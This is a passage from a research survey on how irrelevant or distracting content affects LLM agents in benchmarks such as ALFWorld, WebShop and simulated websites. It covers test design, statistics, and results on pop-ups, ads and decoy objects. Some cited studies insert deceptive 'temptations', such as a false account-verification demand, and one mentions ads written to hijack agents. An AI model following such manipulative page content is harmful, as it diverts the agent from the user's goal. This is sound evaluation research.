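An agent test therefore needs a third condition, with ordinary prose of the same length in the same places. The distraction cost then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{distractor}} = (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{filler}}) + (S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{distractor}})$$

If the success rates are 90% in clean episodes, 88% with filler and 80% with distractors, 2 points of the 10-point drop come from longer input and 8 from what the distractors contain. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses fillers that can serve as a model. For mathematics problems, they include other problems with solutions, problems without solutions, and unrelated Wikipedia and news text. Only the unrelated text would be neutral here. Testers should give the filler the same number of tokens as the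 distractors. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matched the length of its neutral replacements by counting words separated by spaces, which is simpler but can leave the token counts unequal.

Longer prompts can also reach a length limit. If the software then cuts off part of the prompt, the agent may lose the goal or the one line it needed. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that on BABILong, a test of finding facts in long texts, cutting out the middle and keeping a quarter of the text deleted at least one fact in 99.2% of samples. A tester should count how many prompts reach the limit and raise the limit if any do.

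Testing with one amount of distractor text is rarely enough. When Yinuo Liu kept the length at 2,048 tokens and varied the number of contradictory codes, the first code reduced performance more than any later one. A test that only used five codes would have missed this. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) also kept the length fixed and found that performance fell as the density of distractors rose. In ALFWorld, a tester could add 25 sentences to every observation and make 0, 5, 10 or 25 of them distractors, with neutral prose for the rest.

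Finally, the tester has to check that the task is still solvable. With text-only distractors, any sequence of actions that solved the clean episode still works, since the program is unchanged. But the text may still give a sensible agent a reason to do something else, and a person has to read it to detect this. With simulated distractors, the tester should also replay a known solution, because the extra objects may have changed the numbering or given the agent more to search within its step limit.

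Yu and colleagues had three people examine 30 random cases for each benchmark and type of noise, without showing them how agents had scored. A case passed only if all three agreed that the task was intact. Hiding the scores is good practice, because a tester who keeps the distractors that lower scores most will tend to keep ones that break the task. But with a sample of only 30, even if every case passes, up to about 10% of all cases could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 13 games in a set of 134.

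### Sampling error and paired comparison

ALFWorld's 134 test games are few for measuring small effects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant formulas. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ games, the standard error of its success rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{134}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

for a success rate of 90%. With 90% in both conditions and two independent runs, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 7 points or nearly ten games. A measured distraction cost of 5 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, a tester with independent runs would need about 680 games in each condition.

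Pairing makes better use of the same games. Some games are hard for the agent with or without distractors, and comparing each game with itself removes that shared difficulty. Here is an invented result:

| | Succeeds with distractors | Fails with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds when clean** | 108 games | 13 games |
| **Fails when clean** | 4 games | 9 games |

The agent wins 121 clean games and 112 games with distractors, so the distraction cost is 9 games or 6.7 points. Treated as two independent runs, these figures have a margin of 8.0 points, and the cost might be zero. The paired calculation uses only the games whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the 13 games lost with distractors, $c$ the 4 games gained, and $d = (b-c)/n$ the cost. Then

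$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

and the margin shrinks to 5.9 points, which just excludes zero. If distractors had no average effect and only 4 games changed in each direction, the paired margin would be about 4 points instead of 7.

However, the outcome of a game can change between runs even without distractors. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small differences grew into different strategies. A distractor changes the first observation, so it would change some outcomes even if it did not make the agent worse on average.

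Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0, where one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Running each condition several times and averaging the results for each game works better. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve half of them. The smallest difference that counts as significant is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

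Running 134 games five times gives fewer than 670 independent results, because runs of the same game resemble each other, and games in the same room may too. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, and recommends a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For distractors, this means running the clean condition twice. If the method shows a drop in performance from distraction between the two clean runs, it is faulty.

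### What to report

Readers can judge a distraction cost if the tester publishes the following:

- A few complete observations as the agent received them, along with the word lists or added objects and the random seeds.
- The rules for excluding relevant text, how many cases people checked, and how many they rejected.
- The number of sentences and tokens added per observation, and whether old distractors stay in the agent's history.
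- Whether the prompt contains the admissible-action list.
- How many distractors the agent actually encountered. An agent that never opens the cabinet with the extra mugs has not resisted them.
- The step limit, the prompt limit, and the number of prompts that the software cut off.
- Success rates in the clean and neutral-filler conditions and at each dose.
- The number of games lost and gained with distractors, as in the table above.
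- The temperature, the number of runs per condition, and the difference between two clean runs.
- A 95% margin that treats repeated runs of a game as related. If the tester compares many agents or doses, the significance tests also need a correction for the number of comparisons, which *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can calculate.

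## Measured effects in household environments

An early test of irrelevant text, in *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023), used a grid of coloured shapes instead of a household. A language model, the planner, gave instructions such as "Examine noisy dark red tee" (a T shape). An actor trained by reinforcement learning moved around the grid and carried them out, and a reporter told the planner in words what had happened. Each object had a hidden property, and the planner had to send the actor from one object to the next until it found a good one to pick up.

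In the robustness test, the reporter described irrelevant events 20% of the time, for example "I have moved up and right". Both planners succeeded less often, but the drop was smaller for the model with 70 billion parameters (70B) than for the one with 7 billion (7B). None of the five solved examples in their prompts included an irrelevant report. When the researchers used examples in which the planner repeats its instruction after such a report, the 70B planner did as well as it had without irrelevant reports. The 7B planner improved but did not fully recover.

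Without those examples, the 70B planner sometimes started using repetition on its own. At other times it moved on to the next object before receiving a result for the last one, and in one transcript its first four instructions produced only one result. In these transcripts, an irrelevant report replaces the result the planner needed, so part of the drop may be due to delay. Both models are long obsolete and the study is now mostly of historical interest, though larger models also tend to show smaller drops in performance in later household tests.

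### Extra objects that resemble the target

Ye and colleagues tested trained agents with simulated distractors as part of a study of exploration. They made three modified versions of the same 274 ALFWorld games. One version moves the target objects, so a mug may be in a bedroom drawer instead of on the kitchen counter. Another changes what an action requires, so the agent may have to open a container that normally stands open. The third, the distractor version, adds objects that resemble the target.

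Ye and colleagues tested whether exploring before it gets its task helps an agent. The agent first moves around without a goal and writes a summary of what it has found, then gets the task with the summary in its prompt. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning in three ways: on tasks only, on exploration only, and on a mixture with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The reward for exploring was the share of the environment's places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. The table gives success rates on the original games.

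| Model | Training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exploration only | 60.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |
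| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 90.5% | 92.7% |

The agent trained only on tasks did substantially worse on the modified games than on the originals. Mixed training reduced this drop, and the mixed-training agent that explored first had the smallest drop and the highest success rate. So exploring first helped, at least for an agent that had learned to explore.

It is less clear how much of this concerns distractors. Ye and colleagues discuss the three versions together without isolating the harm done by the extra objects. An agent that explores first also spends more steps in the environment, which would help it find a relocated mug even if it is no better at ignoring other objects. The benefit of mixed training may also come largely from getting stuck less often. In failed episodes, the agent trained only on tasks had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error, while the agent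 with mixed training had a rate of 24.9% and recovered from 20.1% of its errors.

The summaries themselves can lower an agent's success. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B summaries written by itself and by other models, and measured how its success in ALFWorld changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had discovered 96.8% of what there was to find, and its summary raised success by 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 had discovered 52.3%, and its summary raised success by 1.9 points. Qwen3-4B had discovered 35.5%, but its own summary lowered success by 2.2 points. The researchers attribute such losses to noisy or incomplete context. If they are right, a bad summary is a kind of distractor that the agent writes for itself, though mistakes in the summary could also lower success.

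Another problem is that the objects added in the distractor version can make a game easier. Ye and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a specific book, where they add several more books in other places. But ALFWorld goals normally name only a type of object, and any object of that type will do, so extra books make it easier to put a book on the desk. The added objects are distractors only if the goal requires one particular object, or if they belong to a similar but different type, such as cups in a game about a mug.

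### A script that solves every unseen game

An agent can do well in ALFWorld while reading almost nothing. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, demonstrate this with Patrol, a script that does not use a language model. It works as follows:

1. From the training games, count how often the type of object in the goal lies in each type of place, and rank the places accordingly.
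2. Visit the places in that order and open any that are closed.
3. At each place, check a single fact: whether an object of the right type is there.
4. If it is, take it and run a fixed routine for the type of task, such as cleaning it at the sink and putting it away.

The Patrol script solves all 134 unseen ALFWorld games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of 140 games in familiar rooms. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld has privileged access to the state of the game, yet it solves only 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of those in familiar rooms. When the goal is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol visits cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds the bowl in the last of these and finishes in ten steps. In one of its two failures, Patrol had to find a ladle that was on a dining table, and it ran out of steps because its ranking put 27 cabinets before the table.

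A version of Patrol that reads only the admissible-action list, without the observation, also solves every unseen game. The list contains "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the agent can see the bowl there, so it includes the one fact that the script checks.

The script works because object placements are similar across ALFWorld's rooms, and Chen and Chen note that it would do worse in less regular environments. It would also pass most distractor tests in ALFWorld, because added thermoses and sponges would not affect its search for a bowl.

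### Six agents with altered observations and action lists

Chen and Chen then tested whether language-model agents behave like this script, with a set of tests that they call LOOKOUT. They used the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, along with four agents that other researchers had trained from them on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. The training methods were PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, the last of which assigns credit to individual steps. Each agent played whole episodes under several conditions:

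- **Empty observations:** the agent gets the true action list, but every observation is blank.
- **Decoy list:** at every place, the list offers to take objects of the target's type, whether or not they are there.
- **Silent failures:** each attempt to handle an object has a 30% chance of having no effect.
- **Hints:** the task description names a place where the target is (true hint) or is not (false hint).

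Success rates on the 134 unseen games were as follows, in percent.

| Condition | 1.5B, untrained | 1.5B, PPO | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, GiGPO | 7B, untrained | 7B, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 18.7 | 91.8 |
| Empty observations | 0.8 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 52.2 | 9.7 | 74.6 |
| Decoy list | 0.8 | 42.5 | 49.3 | 61.2 | 19.4 | 83.6 |
| Empty and decoy | 0.8 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
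| Silent failures | 1.5 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 67.2 | 10.4 | 87.3 |
| True hint | 9.0 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 91.8 | 36.6 | 99.3 |
| False hint | 0.0 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 61.9 | 3.0 | 64.9 |

These conditions remove information, falsify it or change the effects of actions, rather than adding distractors, so they show what the agents rely on. The trained 7B agent won 123 games normally, 100 with blank observations and 112 with the decoy list. Its performance fell sharply only when both the observations and the list were bad, so either one was enough for most of its success. Its results in familiar rooms were similar, at 97.1% normally, 78.6% with blank observations and 89.3% with the decoy list.

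The false hint lowered this agent's performance by 26.9 points. The agent went to the named place first in every game, which was reasonable because it had no reason to doubt the hint. But a wasted trip uses only one or two of the 50 steps, so most of the loss must come from what the agent did after it found nothing there. The hint stays in the task description throughout the episode, and the agent may have kept returning to it.

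Chen and Chen point out that decoy entries and silent failures never occur in the agents' training, so an agent may fail these tests because it has not encountered them before. They suggest training a comparison agent on altered games to test this. They ran each game only once per condition, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### Measuring the response to a single edit

Success rates do not show which piece of text made an agent act as it did. For this, Chen and Chen took 1,376 moments from games that ALFWorld's expert program had solved and edited what the agent reads at that moment. They used four edits, each of which changes the correct next action:

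- Add the target at a place where the expert found nothing and moved on.
- Remove the target from a place where the expert takes it.
- Replace the response to a successful action with "Nothing happens".
- Describe a closed container as open and empty.

They made each edit in the observation alone, in the action list alone, or in both. Let $A_e$ be the action that the edit should make more or less likely, and let $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ be the probabilities that the agent chooses an action $a$ before and after the edit. The agent's responsiveness is

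$$R_e = \sigma_e \left( p_1(A_e) - p_0(A_e) \right)$$

where $\sigma_e$ is 1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely has a responsiveness of 1, and an agent that ignores it has 0.

Suppose an agent looking for a bowl stands at an empty cabinet. In eight attempts at choosing the next action, it never tries to take a bowl. After an edit adds a bowl, it tries to take it in six of eight attempts. Its responsiveness is then 6/8 − 0 = 0.75.

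The table gives averages over the four edits. The last column covers only the false "Nothing happens", with the action list edited to match.

| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | "Nothing happens", both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
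| 7B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The trained 7B agent responded more to the observation, whereas the 1.5B agent with the same training responded more to the list. An agent that used the list to dismiss text-only distractors would barely respond when only the observation was edited. The trained 7B agent's average response to such edits was 0.50, so it evidently does not use the list as a strict filter. However, that average covers four different edits, so it does not show how often the agent would try to use an invented object.

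The last column raises a more serious concern about tests with text-only distractors. An agent that reaches for one gets only "Nothing happens", and five of the six agents almost completely ignored this message. In the episodes with silent failures, the trained 7B agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually discovered the failure later, when its next intended action was impossible, which added 7.4 steps per episode. Acting on the message helps Patrol considerably. With silent failures it solves only 33.6% of unseen games, but if it repeats every action that gets "Nothing happens", it solves all of them again with fewer than two extra steps.

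When Chen and Chen removed the action list altogether, every agent failed every game. The trained 7B agent, for example, wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the program only accepts "coffeetable 1". Distractors can't lower a success rate of zero, so comparing results with and without the list can't show whether the list changes the effect of distraction on agents like these. To make that comparison, a tester would have to explain the naming rules in the prompt or use agents that can manage without the list.

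### Adding one unrelated object

The part of LOOKOUT closest to a distractor test is a control in which Chen and Chen made edits that should not matter. They added an unrelated object or changed the order in which the objects were listed. The added object was never of a type involved in the task or already present.

They measured the change in the agent's choices by total variation, which compares how often each action occurs before and after the edit:

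$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| p_1(a) - p_0(a) \right|$$

The researchers scored how much irrelevant edits to the input changed the agent's choice of actions. The score is 0 if the agent chooses each action as often with the edit as without it, and 1 if the two sets of choices have nothing in common. With eight attempts per input, one changed choice gives 0.125. Because the agent's choices vary even without an edit, the researchers also compared two sets of attempts at the same input. For the trained 7B agent, the score was 0.21 with the irrelevant edits and 0.20 without any edit, so adding one unrelated object or reordering the objects had almost no effect.

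This is good evidence that a single irrelevant object has little effect on this agent's next action, but weak evidence about larger amounts of irrelevant text, such as the 16 or 25 sentences that Liu and colleagues' training method adds at a time in ALFWorld. Small effects can also add up over an episode. If distractors changed one action in a hundred, they would affect about one in ten episodes of ten steps, though the agent could recover from most such changes.

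### Plans for cluttered rooms

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth*, tested larger amounts of irrelevant information in a simpler setting than ALFWorld. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, a list of objects with their coordinates and asked for a complete plan of three or four steps. In one example, the task was to pack a pair of eyeglasses for travel. When the list had only the glasses, their case and a backpack, the model planned every step. When the list had 15 more objects, including a drill, a tape measure and two rocks, the model's plan put the glasses in the case but left out the step of putting the case in the backpack.

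The researchers then varied the number of irrelevant objects in 25 tasks while keeping the needed objects and the instructions the same. They counted how many needed objects each plan mentioned, and looked separately at the needed objects that the request does not name, such as the glasses case.

| Irrelevant objects | Needed objects in the plan | Needed but unnamed objects in the plan |
|---|---|---|
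| 0 | 82.3% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 61.0% |
| 15 | 75.2% | 56.3% |

Objects named in the request appeared in 98.5% of plans without irrelevant objects and 98.1% of plans with 15. Almost all of the decline was in objects that the model had to infer were needed, and half of it occurred with the first five irrelevant objects. The estimates are rough because there were only 25 tasks, and the 95% interval for the drop in how often plans included these unnamed objects runs from 2.1 to 23.2 percentage points. On this measure, plans got worse in nine tasks, stayed the same in 14 and improved in two.

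The effect may be smaller in ALFWorld, because its goals name almost everything the agent needs except an appliance such as the sink or the microwave. An ALFWorld agent can also notice after a few steps that something is missing, whereas Chang and colleagues' model had to get the whole plan right at once. They did not test neutral text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to a longer prompt.

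Where the irrelevant objects appear also matters. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) added objects to the user's request that did not exist in the room. The models had to turn the request into a formal list of goals. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the share of objects the model mentioned that did not exist rose from 3.7% to 25.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 1.0% to 2.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size did not fully protect models, since the share for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 1.5% to 12.8%.

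These figures probably overstate the harm. In one altered request, the user asks the agent to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer. A model that lists "do not touch the printer" as a goal is counted as hallucinating, but it has done what the user asked, and the extra goal would not stop it from shelving the books. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the plans of larger models stayed about as good as before. Distractors in a request come from the user, so an agent has more reason to take them seriously than a jug in an observation.

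### Frontier models

There appears to be no published test that adds irrelevant objects to ALFWorld, or to ScienceWorld, a similar environment with school science experiments, and reports how much the success of a current frontier model falls. The nearest substitute is *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compares models including GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It gave models a description of an entire home, most of it irrelevant, and a request that leaves much unsaid. In one example, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks for her cup and the small table. The agent has to infer that it should close the window and clean the dirty cup.

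In one comparison, the model either planned from the full description or first picked out the relevant objects and then planned from a shortened one. The full description required about 18 times as much input. Li and colleagues measured the share of each task's hidden conditions that the plan fulfilled, in tasks where only the final result counts and in tasks that also require a certain order of steps.

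| Model | Description | Result-only tasks | Tasks with a required order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full | 77.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | Shortened | 81.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Shortened | 43.8% | 15.8% |

Removing irrelevant information raised GPT-5's score by about four points on one kind of task and did not change it on the other. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 26 points on result-only tasks but lost more than five on the others, where it tended to write longer plans with more errors. These changes don't measure the effect of distraction alone, because each model shortened the descriptions itself and sometimes removed objects it needed. In result-only tasks, GPT-5's shortened descriptions kept 96% of the needed objects and Qwen3.5-9B's kept 86.5%.

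Li and colleagues' complete system raised GPT-5's success on result-only tasks from 45.5% to 73.5%. Besides shortening the description to remove clutter, the system makes the model write down the goals before it plans, adds commonly forgotten steps and leaves the individual actions to a fixed program. These other parts probably account for most of the gain, since the shortened description alone helped GPT-5 so little.

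Other recent studies use suitable environments but were designed for different questions. Yu and colleagues, for example, add text to ALFWorld observations but only replay it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and added nothing. The model could have asked what the task was, but it kept acting in 81.3% of its ALFWorld responses and 36.7% of its ScienceWorld responses.

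## Measured effects in web shopping and on web pages

A WebShop agent that buys the wrong product has failed because the purchase ends the episode, whereas a household agent that picks up the wrong mug can put it down again. Web pages also contain many irrelevant products and promotions before a tester adds any, and many of these have links or buttons the agent can use. Irrelevant products can also resemble the target more closely than irrelevant household objects do. For example, an unsuitable shirt is much more similar to the right shirt than a thermos is to a lettuce.

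Irrelevant information is also harder to identify in web shopping. An invented jug has no bearing on where the lettuce is, but a "best seller" label may be a sign that a product is good.

### Following a distractor, wasting steps or ignoring it

Suppose an agent has to buy a desk lamp, and the results page also promotes a jacket. The agent may follow this distractor and buy the jacket. It may open the jacket's page, notice the mistake, and go back to buy the lamp, which wastes two steps. Or it may ignore the jacket.

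An agent that takes a detour and one that ignores the jacket have the same success rate, as long as both finish in time. To detect the detour, a tester also has to record clicks and steps.

An agent can't buy the products promoted by the text-only advertisements in Liu and colleagues' recipe. At worst, it wastes steps, for example by searching for the advertised "thermal layers", or buys something it finds that way.

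Promotions can also mislead an agent that never clicks on them, and counting clicks does not detect these errors. *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for personalised shopping, describes agents that got a product's attributes wrong because of promotional content on the page, or its price wrong because of alternatives shown nearby.

### Pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested ten models on 1,198 web pages with distractions. Each test case has a goal, a screenshot and a labelled set of possible actions, and the agent chooses a single action. The user and the page are both meant to be benign. GPT-4 wrote the distractions, which the researchers inserted into four kinds of scene:

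- **Pop-up box (662 cases):** A box on a shop's homepage suggests something other than the user's goal, such as buying a different phone. The correct action is to decline or close it.
- **Search (250 cases):** The page shows real Google results and one fake result. Clicking any real result is correct.
- **Recommendation (176 cases):** The page shows real Amazon products that match a shopping goal, but an appealing invented product replaces one of them. Choosing a real product is correct.
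- **Chat (110 cases):** The user wants to do something in a Discord chat room, where two accounts have posted a conversation with directions for a different action. The correct action is the one that serves the user's goal.

An action counts as correct, distracted (it follows the inserted content), or invalid (it matches nothing the agent could do on the page). Most models describe their action in words, which a program compares with the labelled actions. Two specialist models give screen coordinates instead, and the program checks which labelled area they fall in.

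The researchers also varied how the agents perceived the page. In the first setting, the agent got only the screenshot. In the second, it first listed everything it could click and then chose. In the third, it got the screenshot and a written list of the available actions, without the labels. The table shows percentages for two of the stronger models. They do not always add up to 100 because some possible actions are neither correct nor distracted and the word matching is approximate.

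| Scene | Model | Correct, screenshot only | Distracted, screenshot only | Correct, with action list | Distracted, with action list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up box | GPT-4o | 86.6 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 26.0 |
| Pop-up box | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 21.7 |
| Search | GPT-4o | 94.0 | 2.4 | 84.4 | 15.2 |
| Search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.6 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommendation | GPT-4o | 92.1 | 8.0 | 94.3 | 5.7 |
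| Recommendation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 21.6 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Chat | GPT-4o | 24.6 | 19.1 | 67.3 | 30.0 |
| Chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.0 | 57.3 | 38.2 |

Weaker models did much worse. With only the screenshot, GLM-4v followed 59.1% of pop-ups and chose the correct action in 4.5% of cases.

The written list reduced invalid actions, from 6.8% to 0.9% for GPT-4o in the pop-up scene, but GPT-4o also followed four times as many pop-ups. This is evidence against trouble reading the screen as the cause. One likely reason for the increase is that closing a box has no obvious connection to the user's goal, so the right entry in the list doesn't stand out.

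Some of the other failures do depend on screenshots. When GPT-4o had to list the clickable elements itself, its rate of invalid actions in the pop-up scene rose to 45.6%. Ma and colleagues found that models often tried to click icons that were visible beside the pop-up but blocked by it. A text environment can avoid this problem by leaving blocked elements out of the observation.

At least one small model also follows distractions in text. Ma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a written description of the page and a list of actions, with no image. The model followed the distraction in 54.3% of pop-up cases and 61.8% of chat cases.

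These rates don't measure how much the distractions worsened performance, because the researchers did not run the same cases without them. Each case also covers only one action, so the test can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake and recovered. Some of the distractions are false rather than merely irrelevant, which makes them less benign than the study's description suggests. The researchers asked GPT-4 for "temptations" that conceal their real purpose. One example wrongly tells a user who wants the weather in Berlin that their location is Shanghai, and another claims that the user must verify their account before continuing.

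### Pop-ups in text

In *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents that read pop-ups as text rarely fell for them. The researchers recorded agents working on simulated websites and a simulated desktop, froze the record at a particular moment and asked each model for the next action. The agents received the page or screen as an accessibility tree, a structured text version that screen readers also use. In the pop-up setting, this text included an advertisement, survey or notification related to the task's subject. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the response was faithful to the context.

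Of 13 models, six never gave a clearly unfaithful response to a pop-up, and five did so in 1% to 2% of cases. The other two were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are slightly more susceptible because they notice more, but GPT-4o was among the six with a rate of zero. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, since o4-mini, which judged the responses, agreed with human judges on only about 76% of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark.

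Zhang and colleagues also suggest that pop-ups are easier to resist in text than in screenshots. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B followed most of Ma and colleagues' pop-ups in text, whereas the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B followed none in MIRAGE-Bench. It could also matter that an agent in MIRAGE-Bench is in the middle of a task and has a whole page of elements to choose from, while in Ma and colleagues' published text example, all three possible actions belong to the pop-up.

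*SusBench* (2025), a test of manipulative web design, found that the best input format for an agent depends on the kind of advertisement. Agents given the page's HTML along with a screenshot were much better at dismissing pop-ups than agents given only the screenshot, probably because the HTML makes a hidden close button easier to find. But the screenshot-only agents were better at avoiding advertisements disguised as ordinary content, by almost 40 percentage points over two of the agents that read HTML.

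*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whole tasks. Its agents use a text-only browser on six simulated websites, including a shop with 2,565 products, and attempt the same tasks with and without pop-ups. In the pop-up version, a cookie notice appears when the agent arrives, and the agent has to close it. On the next page load, an offer to install an app appears. The first link, "Install the app", takes the agent off the site and ends the episode in failure, while "No thanks" leads back to the requested page. The agent gets two extra steps to deal with the interruptions.

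The table gives success rates in English, in percent. Each site has 75 tasks, and the last two columns are averages over all six sites.

| Model | Shop, normal | Shop, with pop-ups | All sites, normal | All sites, with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 90.7 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 50.7 | 85.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.3 | 12.0 | 86.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3 | 25.3 | 64.2 | 32.9 |
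| Gemma3-27B | 46.7 | 14.7 | 52.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 18.7 | 40.9 | 33.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest success rate without pop-ups and the lowest with them, below Llama-3.1-8B. So success without pop-ups poorly predicted success with them, and reading the page as text did not protect these agents from the pop-ups' effects.

The wording of the pop-ups may also matter. On a simulated government site, GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 76.0% to 38.7% in English but only from 76.0% to 68.0% in Bengali, although the tasks and pop-up design were the same.

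However, these pop-ups are obstacles as much as distractors. Every page request returns the same pop-up until the agent dismisses it, so the pop-up changes what the agent's actions do and which action is best. Monjur and colleagues recorded whether each agent accepted the offer, gave up or ran out of steps, but they report only success rates in their results tables, so it is unclear how many agents followed the advertisement and how many got stuck at the cookie notice. They also used the lowest reasoning setting for every model, and more reasoning might have helped.

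*WebForge* (2026), another benchmark for browser agents, adds cookie banners and random pop-ups to its websites as standard, partly for realism. As with VitaBench 2.0, scores on these pages alone do not isolate the effect of distraction.

### Banners and sponsored listings

Advertisements that don't block the page are closer to distractors. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a hotel-booking site with a banner and sponsored listings, and ran each of four agents ten times on each of ten tasks. Most tasks asked for a romantic holiday. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked the banner 59 times. GPT-4o made 56 of its 84 completed bookings through the banner, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 51 of its 70.

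These agents followed the advertisement, but they were not necessarily distracted. The banner offered a discounted romantic stay in Paris, which suited most of the requests. When the task asked for a cheap holiday, the three agents that used the same browser software chose a cheaper hotel in 90% to 100% of runs. They apparently treated the banner as one more offer and rejected it when it didn't fit the request.

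When the banner was a picture with a button on top, Gemini 2.0 Flash also wasted steps in 16% of runs by clicking the button and immediately abandoning that path. Stöckl and Nitu think the model was uncertain whether the button worked, a problem that plain text would avoid.

Agents may also miss advertisements that would serve the user. When agents in *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) had to sign up for a subscription, they used a strip at the bottom of the page or a link in the header, and never the side banners. An advertisement may therefore get few clicks because of its place on the page, so a low click count is weak evidence that the agent judged the advertisement irrelevant.

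Advertisements that attackers write to hijack an agent, the subject of *AdInject* (2025), are a different problem.

### Random labels and positions

To isolate the effect of a label, a tester has to assign it at random. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulated shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The agent saw eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or washing machines, and had to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, randomizing the products' positions and labels ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning that few were left) and making small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. They ran the experiment with screenshots and again with a plain text list. For Gemini, the text version used only 100 pages per kind of product.

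From the choices, they estimated a weight $\beta$ for each label. If the agent would choose a product with probability $p$ without the label, it chooses it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

with the label. For GPT-4.1 reading text, the weight of "Sponsored" is −1.815, so $e^{\beta}$ is about 0.163, and a product with a 10% chance falls to 0.0163 / 0.9163, or 1.8%. The table shows what happens to a product that starts at 10%.

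| Label and format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored", screenshot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
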